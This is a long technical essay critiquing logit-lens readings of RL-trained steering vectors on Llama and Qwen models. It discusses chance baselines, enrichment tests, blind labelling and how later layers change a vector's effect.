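### The published groups

The resulting table lists four groups from three layers:

| Layer | Group | Sample tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Source code and software testing | tostring, ComponentFixture, .SQL, standalone, -independent, fault, 203, @a, \Context |
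| 2 | Names of people and places | Antonio, Pelosi, Baldwin, Cumberland, Switzerland, Peg, Salv- |
| 17 | Accuracy, validation and logical necessity | correctness, correct, precision, necessity, possibility, confirmation, answer, goal, directly, derive, deriving |
| 30 | Causal and contrastive connectives | Because, because, 因为, Therefore, donc, However, однако, jedoch, Given, Here, step |

The published code uses a library that numbers layers from zero. If the table does the same, layer 30 is the second to last of the 32, and only one layer runs after its vector enters. Layer 17 would have 14 layers after it, and layer 2 would have 29.

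The connectives form the clearest group. "Because" and 因为 share no characters, nor do "however" and the Russian однако, so the connection must be their meaning or use. GSM8K is in English, so training had little occasion to reward a Chinese or German connective directly. The foreign words more likely score high because their rows in W_U resemble those of the English ones. "Given", "Here" and "step" fit less well because none expresses a cause or a contrast, though all three are common in worked solutions.

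The layer-17 group is looser. "Correctness", "correct", "precision" and "confirmation" relate to checking, but "answer", "goal", "directly" and "derive" would fit equally well in a text that tries to solve a problem without checking the work. The label "validation" describes the first four well and the others only on a generous reading. "Working towards an answer" would also cover most of the list, and it suggests a different function for the vector.

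At layer 2, the programming label depends on a few clear tokens. "ComponentFixture" belongs to a testing tool for web applications, and "tostring" and ".SQL" also come from code. But "standalone", "fault" and "-independent" are ordinary English. The table lists "203" as a web server status code, but a reader could just as well count it as a number, since the vector was trained on arithmetic. Ambiguous tokens like these seem to confirm programming as the topic once a reader has settled on it.

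Sinii and colleagues give two different explanations for the names. Their table describes them as names that often occur together in news articles or databases, while their text connects them with GSM8K, whose problems often feature named characters and places. "Antonio" could well appear in a school problem, but "Pelosi" and "Cumberland" fit the news better. It is also unclear why favouring names in general would help. A solution should use the names in its problem, and a fixed vector raises "Antonio" just as much when the problem is about somebody else.

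### From a list to a computation

Sinii and colleagues assign each layer a role. They were surprised to find programming terms at layer 2, and suggest that the model uses structural parallels between code and mathematical notation. They take the words at layer 17 as a sign that the model uses its middle layers to check each reasoning step before going on. They describe layer 30 as the final stage, which connects statements and guides the flow of the answer.

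The lists can show at most that some of the top tokens form a token family. Concluding that verification happens at layer 17 requires three more claims: that the vector makes the model represent something about correctness at that layer, that later layers use this to compare a reasoning step with what it should be, and that the result of that comparison changes what the model writes, for instance by making it correct an error. Any of these could be true, but none follows from the words "precision" and "confirmation".

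The account also confuses the order of the layers with the order of steps in a solution. A model runs every token through all its layers. When it reads or writes "Antonio has 12 apples", layers 2, 17 and 30 each operate on every token, including "has". Layer 17 is therefore midway through the computation for a single token, not midway through the solution, and layer 30 is near the end of that computation whether the token opens the solution or closes it. The layers don't follow the course of an argument, even though the topics in the table resemble one, going from the names in the problem through checking to "therefore".

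Since the layer-17 vector is the same at every position, it also contains no information about whether the model has just finished a step or made a mistake. Later layers could combine the vector with such information from the state, so it might still indirectly strengthen a check that the model already performs.

A more direct test would remove the layer-17 vector, keep the other 31, and give the model partial solutions with a planted arithmetic error. If the vector supports verification, the model should correct fewer of these errors without it. A general drop in accuracy wouldn't be enough to show this, because a vector could raise accuracy in many ways unrelated to checking.

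The claim about layer 30 is easier to check by counting. A vector that favours connectives this near the output should make the model write more of them, at least where they were already plausible. Neighbouring layers can behave differently, though. In their follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that the last layer's vector mainly boosts words that open a solution, such as "To" and "Step".

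### Thirty-two vectors trained together

Sinii and colleagues trained the vectors jointly, which also makes it harder to interpret one layer at a time. The model reached 87.22% accuracy with all 32 vectors, so that figure doesn't show how much the vector at layer 17 contributes, or whether accuracy would drop without it.

All the vectors are also added to the same residual stream. Apart from how the layers respond to them, the final state contains the sum of all 32 vectors, so their direct effects on the logits add up before the final rescaling. If we moved the part of the layer-30 vector that favours connectives to layer 17, the combined direct effect would be the same, but the connectives would now appear in the middle of the network. The move could change the model's output only indirectly, through how later layers respond to the vectors.

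The position of a token family in the table therefore can't show alone that the model divides its work between layers in the same way. There may well be a reason that training put connectives near the end, such as that a vector added late disturbs fewer later computations. But that reason concerns indirect effects, so finding it requires running the model. It would also be useful to add a projection of the sum of all 32 vectors to the table, since this gives the direct effect of the set that produced the accuracy score.

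### Three layers out of many

The eight runs of the first version produced 240 vectors: 128 for the two Llama models and 112 for the two Qwen models, which have 28 layers each. The table covers three of these vectors, all from the same run. Sinii and colleagues call the groups representative but don't explain how they chose the three layers. They also don't show whether layers 16 and 18 give lists similar to layer 17's, or whether the vectors trained on MATH give the same words.

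The table also shows only some of each layer's tokens, printing 38 of the 150 kept across the three layers (50 per layer). Some of the omitted tokens may belong to the same groups, and others may be fragments with no theme. The table leaves out the cosine values, although o3 received scores with the tokens, so a reader can't tell whether "correctness" scored far above the rest of the vocabulary or just high enough to make the top 50.

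Three clear lists are a reasonable way to introduce an idea in a short paper, but they can't show how common readable vectors are. Choosing the tidiest lists from 240 vectors could produce a table like this one even if most of the vectors were unreadable. This doesn't make the groups wrong, but whether groups this coherent could arise by chance remains an open question until someone applies the same procedure to vectors unrelated to the task.

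### What the original paper concedes

Sinii and colleagues list two limitations. They tried only a narrow range of training settings, and a wider search over learning rates and the number of solutions per problem might turn up cases where the vectors fail. The second limitation is that the lens misses indirect effects, which may contradict the reading at a given layer. They recommend probing classifiers, causal interventions and the analysis of circuits as ways to learn more. (A probing classifier is a small model trained to detect some property in a larger model's states.)

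This concession most affects the paper's boldest claims, those about layer 2, because 29 layers can transform whatever the vector adds there before it reaches the output. It hardly affects the claim that the layer-30 vector favours connectives, since only one layer is left to alter the result. The programming terms at layer 2 might result from multiplying an early vector by a matrix made for the final state, in which case they would need no explanation in terms of code and mathematical notation.

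Later evidence gives some support to this worry. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), vectors at lower and intermediate layers recovered most of the accuracy gained through reinforcement learning, even though their token readings were diffuse. Vectors near the output gave more concentrated readings but worked less well.

### From logical connectors to "coherent token directions"

The work exists in two main versions with different abstracts. In the May 2025 preprint, Sinii and colleagues wrote that the vectors "consistently boost token groups linked to structured languages and logical connectors". They presented this as fitting the demands of quantitative reasoning. The same abstract appears in the listing for ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the November 2025 version, published at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, they wrote instead that the vectors "amplify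 coherent token directions".

The later wording is more cautious in some ways. It omits "consistently", which is an improvement because a table of three layers from one run can't establish consistency. The abstract also no longer names the groups or ties them to the needs of the task. But this makes it harder to say what would count against the claim. One can check whether a vector favours logical connectors by looking for them, whereas "coherent" could mean that o3 assigns the list a theme, that its tokens resemble each other more than random ones do, or that similar tokens come up in every run. A vector could have one of these properties without the others.

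In the new abstract, Sinii and colleagues still write that the analysis gives clearer insight into the model's internal computations, although they repeat the limitation about later layers in the conference version.

The paper's main argument changed more between versions than its interpretation of the vectors did. The first abstract is about whether reinforcement learning creates skills or amplifies existing ones. The central result in the second is that training about 0.0016% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model is enough. Sinii and colleagues moved the GSM8K and MATH results to an appendix and based the main text on a wider range of models and benchmarks. The token table stayed essentially the same and still comes from the Instruct model trained on GSM8K. The additional runs strengthen the evidence that such vectors raise accuracy, but the interpretation still rests on the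 same three lists of tokens.

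## Testing whether a token family could be chance

The top 50 tokens for a random direction often include a nameable group, and a lenient enough reader will almost always find one. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens contains thousands of possible groups, from kinship terms to Java method names, and a reader who hasn't chosen one beforehand can accept any of them. Related tokens also have similar rows in W_U, so a direction that happens to favour "because" tends to favour "Because" and 因为 too. Some tokens reach the top of many lists. If tokens are ranked by dot product and nearly all rows have the same length, a token whose row is 50% longer enters a random direction's top 50 about 32 times as often as the others. A researcher with vectors from 32 layers can also choose which layers to print.

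Geva and colleagues measured part of this effect. They examined ten random vectors along with the models' own value vectors, drawing the random ones from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Annotators tied 16% of the random vectors' top tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 22.7% in the model trained on Wikipedia text, less than half the shares for the real vectors. The annotators found about one concept for every two random vectors, so someone who searched a few dozen could fill a table with groups of at least four tokens.

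A group of names is weak evidence that a vector means something, and a group with a shared meaning is better evidence. In GPT-2, the annotators assigned 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens to groups with a shared meaning, but only 4% of the random vectors' top tokens. That ratio is six to one, compared with a little over two to one for all groups together. In the Wikipedia model, the only groups they found in the random vectors were names. Geva and colleagues had added names as a category because names make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. The percentages are rough because ten lists are a small sample.

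### How high a random cosine gets

The cosine between a fixed row of W_U and a random direction in d dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, d is 4,096 and the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The token at the top of a list is the best of 128,256, though, so its cosine is much higher than that of a typical token. If the N rows were independent, the highest cosine would be about

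√(2 ln N / d)

The formula gives 0.076 for Llama, slightly higher than the 0.070 from a more exact calculation. In a random direction's top-50 list, the cosine would decline very gradually, from about 0.070 for the first token to about 0.052 for the fiftieth.

In their follow-up paper, Sinii and colleagues report maximum cosines of 0.37 for a Qwen model and 0.12 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both for vectors trained alone at the last layer. The Qwen model has 3,584 dimensions and about 152,000 rows, so its chance maximum is about 0.075, roughly a fifth of the reported value.

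Llama's cosine of 0.12 is less than twice the chance maximum, but it lies 7.7 standard deviations from zero, and the probability that a random direction would score that high with any token is about one in a billion. The squared cosine is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the token's row. It is 14% for the Qwen vector, 1.4% for the Llama vector and 0.5% for the best token of a random direction. The Llama vector therefore aligns with its top token more than chance would explain, but that token's row accounts for very little of the vector.

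Real token rows aren't independent, but this can't push the maximum for a random direction much higher. The one-in-a-billion figure is the sum of the separate probabilities for all 128,256 tokens, which is an upper limit however the rows are related. Related rows have a larger effect on which tokens appear together. Llama's ten highest tokens have cosines between 0.08 and 0.12, and six of them are spellings of "final", which shouldn't be counted as six separate pieces of evidence.

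A bigger problem is that the calculation treats all directions as equally likely, while training favors some over others. For a vector added after the last layer, the gradient of a token's log probability is roughly that token's row in W_U, minus the average row weighted by the model's current probabilities, with the gains applied. Each training step therefore adds and subtracts the rows of tokens that the model has just written. Even if a coin toss decided which solutions earned the point, the vector would still be built largely from the rows of words common in solutions, and its highest cosine would probably exceed 0.07. A vector trained at the last layer is therefore likely to have a cosine above the chance level for random directions, even if training on the reward has produced nothing useful.

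### Counting hits on a fixed list

In an invented example, a researcher lists 120 connective tokens before looking at any vector, then finds five of them in a vector's top 50. A random draw of 50 tokens from the vocabulary of 128,256 would contain 50 × 120 / 128,256 = 0.047 connectives on average. The probability of drawing five or more is about 1.3 in a billion under the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and about 2 in a billion under the simpler Poisson approximation.

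This calculation, called an enrichment test, assumes that finding one connective on the list doesn't make another more likely. Suppose a random direction gives "because" a score four standard deviations above average, which easily puts it in the top 50. A token whose row has a cosine of 0.7 with the row of "because" then has a 22% chance of making the list, compared with 0.04% for a token chosen at random.

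An extreme case shows how much this matters. If the whole vocabulary consisted of groups of five near-synonyms that always entered a list together, there would be about 25,650 groups, 24 of them connectives, and each top-50 list would contain ten groups. The average number of connectives per list would still be 0.047, but the probability of finding at least five would be 0.9%, or roughly one in a hundred instead of one in a billion. Every list would also consist of ten neat families, whatever the vector.

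Real vocabularies fall somewhere between these two cases, and finding out where requires the actual W_U. The researcher can generate 10,000 random vectors, score the tokens for each one as for the learned vector, and count the connectives among each vector's top 50 tokens. If 30 of these top-50 lists contain five or more connectives, the p-value is 31/10,001, or about 0.3%. Adding one to both numbers prevents an estimate of exactly zero. The procedure takes about five trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor finishes in seconds.

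### Which vectors to compare with

The result depends on what the comparison vectors have in common with the learned one.

| Comparison vector | What it shares with the learned vector | What an excess over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Only the number of coordinates | A lucky direction |
| Learned vector with its coordinates shuffled | The same set of numbers | An effect of a few very large values, wherever they sit |
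| Difference between the model's states on two unrelated texts | The layer, and a direction the model actually uses | A bias common to all directions in use at that layer |
| Vector trained with randomly assigned rewards | The training method, the problems and the model's own solutions | An effect of training on this kind of text, whatever the reward |

Sinii and colleagues couldn't usefully compare their trained vectors with untrained ones, because the vectors started at zero and a zero vector ranks no token above any other.

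Training with random rewards is the closest comparison, but it takes by far the most compute. Sinii and colleagues needed between about 9 and 120 hours per model on 16 H100 GPUs to train the vectors for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. With 19 such controls, the smallest possible p-value is one in 20. It is therefore sensible to run the less demanding comparisons first and train controls only for families that pass them. If a family of connectives appeared equally often after random rewards, the vector would still favour connectives, but the family would reflect how mathematical solutions are written rather than what made some of them correct.

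### Enrichment tests on sparse-autoencoder features

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) applied enrichment tests to directions found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's states as sums of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Bloom and Lin projected the features of one layer of the smallest GPT-2 model through its unembedding matrix and tested the 5,000 features with the most skewed token scores.

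The method comes from systems biology, where researchers test whether a known set of genes is concentrated at one end of a ranking. The test goes down the entire ranked vocabulary, keeping a running sum that rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. A large departure from zero means the set is concentrated near the top or the bottom. This uses much more information than a top-50 list. Judging by its highest tokens, one feature seemed to raise mainly two-letter tokens in capitals preceded by a space. Judging by the full ranking, it seemed to raise tokens in capitals generally.

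Bloom and Lin's sets ranged from 216 past-tense verbs to 33,135 tokens that begin with a space. Those 33,135 make up about two thirds of GPT-2's vocabulary, so a random list of 50 tokens would contain about 33 of them. Finding 35 in a feature's top 50 would therefore be close to what chance predicts, but finding ten from their set of the 300 most common boys' names would be very unlikely by chance. Set size didn't seem to explain every difference in scores. Some sets generally scored higher than others across features, and base-form verbs never scored as high as some smaller verb sets.

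A raw enrichment score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for that token set. Bloom and Lin thought it premature to calculate p-values, so they examined the features with the highest scores instead. Scoring random directions against the same sets would supply the baselines and show how much of the difference between sets comes from the geometry of W_U and how much from what the features represent.

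Fixing the sets beforehand stops a reader from inventing a group to fit the tokens, but the sets can contain errors or overlap. The software that sorted tokens into parts of speech classed "Viking", "Ring" and "String" as verbs ending in "-ing". One feature scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, largely because many English verbs use the same form for both. Telling which set the feature matches would require comparing tokens that belong to only one of them, such as "began" and "begun".

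A high score can also suggest a description that is too specific. One feature scored highly for boys' names and not for girls' names, but common boys' names weren't its most strongly promoted tokens. The promoted tokens also included titles such as "Mr", and the most suppressed ones related to women. When Bloom and Lin looked at the texts that activated the feature, it seemed to respond often to punctuation after "he" or "his". The feature was related to gender, but not specifically to boys' names.

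Their work also suggests a test that needs no word list. For most features, the scores over the whole vocabulary were roughly normally distributed, with some outliers that were often related tokens. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and skewness measures how lopsided it is. If a learned vector's scores have no heavier tails than those of random directions, its top tokens don't stand out from the rest of the vocabulary, so there is little reason to name them.

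### Labelling the lists blind

Word lists fixed in advance can't reveal a family that nobody thought of, so exploratory work still requires inspecting the tokens. Sinii and colleagues used o3 for this. The first version of their paper has no random-vector control, including in its appendices, and the follow-up has none for its token lists. The published groups therefore don't show whether o3 would name a topic in nearly every random list or in hardly any.

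One could easily run the missing control by projecting 100 random vectors through Llama's W_U, mixing their token lists with the 32 real ones, and sending them all to o3 with the original prompt. Sinii and colleagues gave o3 each token with its score, but the control would have to remove the scores, because anyone who knows the chance level can recognise a list as random if its cosines never go much above 0.07. A second round could permit the answer "no common topic" and require o3 to assign every token either to a group or to none. Geva and colleagues instructed their annotators to assign tokens this way, and told them nothing about the vector behind a list.

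People should also label at least some of the lists, without knowing which ones are real. The annotators in that experiment needed an average of 8.5 minutes per vector, so 132 lists of 30 tokens would take one person about 19 hours. Geva and colleagues also think that people miss many patterns, because some depend on obscure words or specialised knowledge. A language model recognises more rare words and may find patterns that people miss, but it may also report more patterns that aren't there. The random lists measure how often it does that. If o3 named a topic in 90% of the real lists and 80% of the random ones, its labels would carry little information, even if each one looked convincing.

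A different approach asks raters to find the word that doesn't belong. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced this intruder-word test in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) to evaluate topic models, which sort the words of a text collection into themes. A rater sees five words from one topic and a sixth that is unlikely in that topic but prominent in another. If the five belong together, the sixth is easy to spot. A rater who guesses is right one time in six, so guessing would produce eight or more correct answers out of 20 only about 1% of the time.

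For a learned vector, the intruder should come from another vector's top tokens and match the other tokens in the list in language, capitalisation and leading space. Otherwise raters may pick it out by its form. The list should also contain each word only once, because raters can see that "solution" doesn't belong with five spellings of "final" without finding a shared theme.

The choice of the other five words matters just as much. Taking them from a group that o3 has already put together mostly tests whether o3 can form a coherent group, which it could probably do from a random list too. Taking them at random from all 50 tokens avoids this problem but is too strict, because a family of ten would contribute only one of the five on average. A compromise is to split the list in half. The labeller sees one half and proposes a label. A second rater, who sees the label but not the first half,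 then uses it to pick out the other half's tokens from a mix that includes tokens from random lists. An invented label shouldn't help the second rater do better than chance.

### Allowing for the search

Picking the best result from many layers and word lists makes a chance match more likely. Testing 20 word lists at 32 layers means 640 tests, and about six of them will reach a p-value of 1% by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.008%. Estimating a p-value that low requires at least 12,800 random vectors.

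This correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do if neighbouring layers have similar vectors. One can instead generate many complete sets of 32 comparison vectors, run the same search on each set, and count how often its smallest p-value is at least as small as the real set's. If the learned vectors are similar at neighbouring layers, the comparison vectors should be too.

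Sinii and colleagues could avoid most of this with the vectors they already have, which they trained for the same Llama model on both GSM8K and MATH. They could use the GSM8K vectors to choose a token family and a layer, write the word list, and then count the listed tokens once in the MATH vector for the same layer. Because this would be a single planned count, it would need no correction for multiple comparisons.

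Finding the same words in a separately trained vector is generally good evidence that they aren't there by chance, because two unrelated directions share almost none of their top tokens. Geva and colleagues found an overlap of about 0% between the top 30 tokens of real and random vectors. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained text-detection vectors separately on four language models, and "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing" appeared on the machine-written side for all four. If each model had contributed 80 tokens drawn at random from the same 50,000, we would expect all four to share less than one millionth of a token on average. Chance is not a plausible explanation, even if we count "utilization" and "utilizing" as one word. The agreement doesn't show how the models use these words, since a preference for them in the machine-written training texts could produce it in any model.

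### The published groups

By these standards, the names at layer 2 are the weakest of the four groups that Sinii and colleagues published. Groups of names were the only ones that annotators found in the Wikipedia model's random vectors, where they made up 22.7% of the top tokens. The seven names in the table would be 14% of a 50-token list, although the full list may contain more. Llama has a different vocabulary, which may give random lists fewer names, but until someone counts the names in those lists, the ones at layer 2 are what one would expect from a vector with no readable content at that layer.

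The programming group has a similar problem, because many tokens could belong to it. Llama 3.1 has a separate token for every string of up to three digits, 1,110 in all, so about one random list in three would contain a number that somebody could read as a status code. "@a" could come from code, an email address or a username. If a lenient reader would accept 18% of the vocabulary as possible programming terms (an invented figure), a random list of 50 would contain nine on average, the same number as in the table. "ComponentFixture" and "tostring" are more specific, but a vocabulary made partly from source code contains many such tokens.

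The group at layer 17 has a shared meaning, which Geva and colleagues' annotators rarely found in random vectors. Its eleven printed tokens reduce to nine words if "correct" is counted with "correctness" and "derive" with "deriving". Several others are abstract nouns with similar endings, such as "necessity" and "possibility", and their rows may be alike for that reason alone. A list of checking words written in advance would probably include "check", "verify" and "error", but none of these was printed. The group may well be more than chance, but it would match a list of formal academic words better than a list of validation words.

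The connectives at layer 30 are the strongest case. Their meanings can be checked in a dictionary (因为 means "because" and "donc" means "therefore"), so the group depends less on an imaginative labeller than one containing "203", "@a" and "fault". Translations are weaker evidence against chance, because they have similar rows in the unembedding matrix and their logits tend to rise together. The eight clear connectives in the table therefore count as three meanings: "because", "therefore" and "however".

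Three meanings are still unlikely to appear by chance. In the imaginary vocabulary of five-token groups, about one random list in ten million would contain three groups of connectives. The real probability must be higher, since words like "because" and "however" occur in similar contexts and probably have related rows. One could estimate how much higher by multiplying ten thousand random vectors by Llama's own W_U and checking the top tokens against a fixed list of connectives.

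## Why early- and middle-layer readings can mislead

The logit lens leaves out a vector's indirect effect, and the earlier the vector is added, the more layers can contribute to that effect. A vector added after the last layer passes through only the final normalisation and W_U, so its token list covers nearly all of its effect on the logits, but one added after layer 2 of Llama 3.1 passes through 29 more layers first.

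### The direct effect and the later layers' response

Suppose the vector s enters after layer ℓ, and we run the same text through the model with and without it. The final state is the state after layer ℓ plus whatever the later layers add, so subtracting one run from the other gives

change in the final state = s + change in what layer ℓ+1 adds + … + change in what the last layer adds

This equation is exact. Multiplying every term by W_U splits the logit change the same way, apart from the final rescaling. The first term is the direct effect, and the others sum to the indirect effect.

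Reading a state with the logit lens sets the later layers' additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Reading a vector requires only that the later layers add the same thing with the vector as without it, however large that addition is.

For a short vector, a matrix called the Jacobian describes how they respond. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of change in coordinate j of the state after layer ℓ. Writing J for this matrix and I for the identity matrix, and leaving out the gains and the final rescaling, we get to first order

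final shift ≈ J s

logit change ≈ W_U J s = W_U s + W_U (J − I) s

The lens shows W_U s, while the model's output follows W_U J s. After the last layer J equals I and the two agree.

In an invented model with two coordinates, the row of "therefore" is (1, 0), the row of "wait" is (0, 1), and the vector s is (1, 0). The lens gives "therefore" a score of 1 and "wait" a score of 0. If a later layer adds three times the first coordinate to the second, then Js = (1, 3), and the vector raises "wait" three times as much as "therefore". If the same layer also erases the first coordinate, then Js = (0, 3), and the vector doesn't raise "therefore".

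In a real model, J differs from one text to the next. Steering also usually adds the vector at every position, so the shift at one position includes effects that attention carries over from earlier positions. The total shift is a sum of such products, one for the position itself and one for each earlier position.

### How a shift changes on its way through the network

In their follow-up paper, Sinii and colleagues trained a single-layer vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested whether an early layer's vector turns into a later layer's vector as it passes through the model. For each token, they computed the shift at every later layer, which is the difference between the states with and without the early vector. They then compared each shift with the average shift at that layer and with the vector trained for that layer.

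The table gives the mean cosines for the vector that enters after layer 2, counting layers from zero.

| Layer | Qwen: with the average shift | Qwen: with that layer's own vector | Llama: with the average shift | Llama: with that layer's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

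The shift soon becomes nearly orthogonal to the later layers' own vectors. In Llama some of the cosines fall to about 0.02, the chance level for random directions, while in Qwen they stay somewhat above it. An early vector therefore doesn't work by turning into a later one.

The shift also depends increasingly on the text. At the last layer of either model, its cosine with the average shift is about 0.55, so only around 30% of its squared length lies along the average direction. Even a perfect token list for the average shift would leave out most of this vector's effect at any particular token.

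Sinii and colleagues then compared the average final shifts that vectors at different layers produce. In Qwen, the shifts from all layers except the last have pairwise cosines of at least 0.75. They form two groups, layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26. The last layer's shift has a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest. Sinii and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Llama.

Two vectors can therefore have different readings but a similar effect on the output. When the shift from Qwen's layer-2 vector reaches layer 14, it has a cosine of 0.11 with the vector trained there, and the two vectors' token lists could easily have nothing in common. Yet both vectors push the final state in much the same average direction. If one list contained programming terms and the other contained words about validation, the difference could come mostly from the layers where the vectors were added.

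Two vectors with a cosine of 0.75 can still have different top tokens, because they share only 56% of their squared length. A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate a cosine, and Belrose and colleagues found two such coordinates in the states of Pythia 12B, another openly released model. Comparing the average final shifts after multiplying them by the gains and W_U would show how far their agreement extends to tokens.

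These were also single-layer vectors, whereas the vectors behind the published token groups were trained jointly, which may lead vectors at different layers to do different things. The result shows that vectors with different token lists can have the same effect, but not that the vectors at Llama's layers 2, 17 and 30 did.

The last-layer vector is the easiest to read but the least typical. In Qwen, it raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%, while the layer-14 vector raised it to 40.0%. A successful reading at the last layer therefore provides little evidence about how the stronger vectors work.

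### One layer before the end

A vector at the second-to-last layer has one layer left to pass through. That layer runs attention and then its feed-forward part, so one can test each in turn. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector to enter before Qwen's last layer, then added it at other points.

Adding the vector after the whole layer removes the indirect effect and keeps the effect that the logit lens describes. Accuracy fell when the vector was added there, and the remaining effect was comparable to that of the last-layer vector. Adding it between attention and the feed-forward part preserved over half of the gain, so Sinii and colleagues consider the feed-forward part the main contributor.

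To find the rest, they added the vector inside single attention heads, which carry information between positions. A head's queries and keys set how much weight each position gets, and its values determine what the head copies from there. Changing the queries or keys of any one head had little effect. Adding the vector to only the values of head 1, along with the feed-forward path, accounted for the rest.

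A change to the values has a simple result, because a head's weights always sum to one. If a_t is the weight on position t, v_t the value there, and w what the steering vector contributes to every value, the head's output is

Σ a_t (v_t + w) = Σ a_t v_t + w

If we ignore the normalisation before attention, the head converts the steering vector into a second fixed vector, w, and adds it to the residual stream just before the feed-forward part. This w is the same wherever the head attends. A logit-lens reading of the original vector omits w. Sinii and colleagues also trained a new vector to add right after attention, and it reached 38.8%, slightly above the original's 36.9%.

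Sinii and colleagues then measured how the original vector shifts token probabilities when it is added after attention. It made "To" more likely as the first word of the solution and favoured process words, for example "calculations" over "solution". It also made line breaks and the marker that opens a Python comment more likely. They suggest that the process words may keep the model from finishing too early.

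Llama scored 11.7% without a vector and 20.1% with the penultimate vector in its usual place. Adding that vector after the last layer instead gave a score close to the last-layer vector's 14.7%. The direct effect therefore explains only about a third of the gain, even though only one layer comes after the vector's usual place. Skipping only attention kept about 70% of the gain. No single head accounted for the rest, so several heads may contribute together.

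A vector trained for insertion after Llama's attention did as well as the original (19.9%). That doesn't prove that the original bypasses attention, because the new vector may raise accuracy in a different way. The same caveat applies to Qwen.

When only one layer follows a vector, that layer may well preserve the vector's preference for certain tokens and still produce most of the vector's benefit. The vector at Llama's layer 30 could therefore favour connectives, as its token list suggests, but help the model mainly in some other way.

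A later layer can also weaken a vector without any sign of this in the vector's token list. Qwen's vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached about 21%, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the drop to the normalisation at the input of layer 25. When they trained a vector for insertion just after that step, most of the loss disappeared.

### The same vector in related models

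A model and its fine-tuned version usually have similar unembedding matrices, so a vector's top tokens should be similar in both. If those tokens described what the vector does, its effect should also be similar in both. Sinii and colleagues tested whether the effect is similar by moving all-layer vectors between related models. They report a normalised gain, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means as much improvement as the model's own vectors bring. The table shows average accuracy (%) for five of the cases.

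| Vectors trained on | Added to | No vectors | Transferred vectors | Own vectors | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 15.8 | 42.8 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 | −0.34 |

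Most transfers helped, and Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the relevant directions. The figure of −0.34 represents a loss of one point where the model's own vectors add only three, so it is less serious than it looks. The 0.05 is stronger evidence that an effect can disappear, because the transferred vectors add 1.5 points where the model's own add more than 28.

The effect can even disappear within one model when the prompt format changes. With the format used for the base Llama, the base model's vectors raised the Instruct version's accuracy from 3.3% to 17.0%. With a different format, accuracy barely moved, from 11.8% to 11.7%. The vectors and weights were the same in both cases, so their logit-lens readings were too. The vectors may have produced some of the 14-point gain by making up for an unfamiliar prompt.

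Accuracy can rise or fall for many reasons, so these transfers don't show which part of the response changed. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines one behaviour, backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another, typically starting with "Wait". The reasoning model used in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that often backtracks.

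Ward and colleagues computed their vector by subtraction instead of training it. GPT-4o marked the backtracking in 300 texts written by the reasoning model. The researchers ran the base model on these texts and averaged its layer-10 states from roughly 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking event. They subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the texts. Because the first average covers positions before the word "Wait", the vector may capture something that leads to backtracking rather than capturing the word itself.

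Adding this vector to the reasoning model reliably increased the share of "wait" and "hmm" in its output. Adding it to the base model did not, even though the vector was computed from the base model's own states. A vector computed from the reasoning model's states had a cosine of about 0.74 with the first one and also worked only in the reasoning model. In the first-order formula, s stayed the same and J changed.

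Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector simply raises the logits of backtracking words. Using the W_U matrix of each model, they averaged the vector's plain dot products with the rows for all tokens containing "wait" or "but". The layer-10 vector had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers scored positively but were less effective for steering, so a researcher who chose the vector with the clearest token list would have picked one of the less effective ones.

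The score is rather crude. Taken literally, "all tokens containing 'but'" includes "button" and "attribute", and averaging over such tokens can hide a rise in the few relevant ones. A vector with a score near zero could also still make the relevant tokens more likely, if the average across the vocabulary is below zero. But the score did rise for later layers, so it can detect a strong direct preference.

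Adding random noise to the reasoning model's states also made "wait" somewhat more frequent, though the vector had a far larger effect. Noise doesn't directly favour any token, so the increase most likely comes from how the later layers respond to a disturbed state.

The vector's meaning is still unclear. In a summary on LessWrong, Ward and colleagues write that they considered whether it represents "uncertainty" but found the evidence inconclusive. The direction is present in many states where no backtracking follows, and backtracking also occurs without it. Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model, but their experiment still gives a clear example of a vector whose effect depends on later layers and doesn't appear in its token list.

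### Other coordinates, and directions that W_U barely reads

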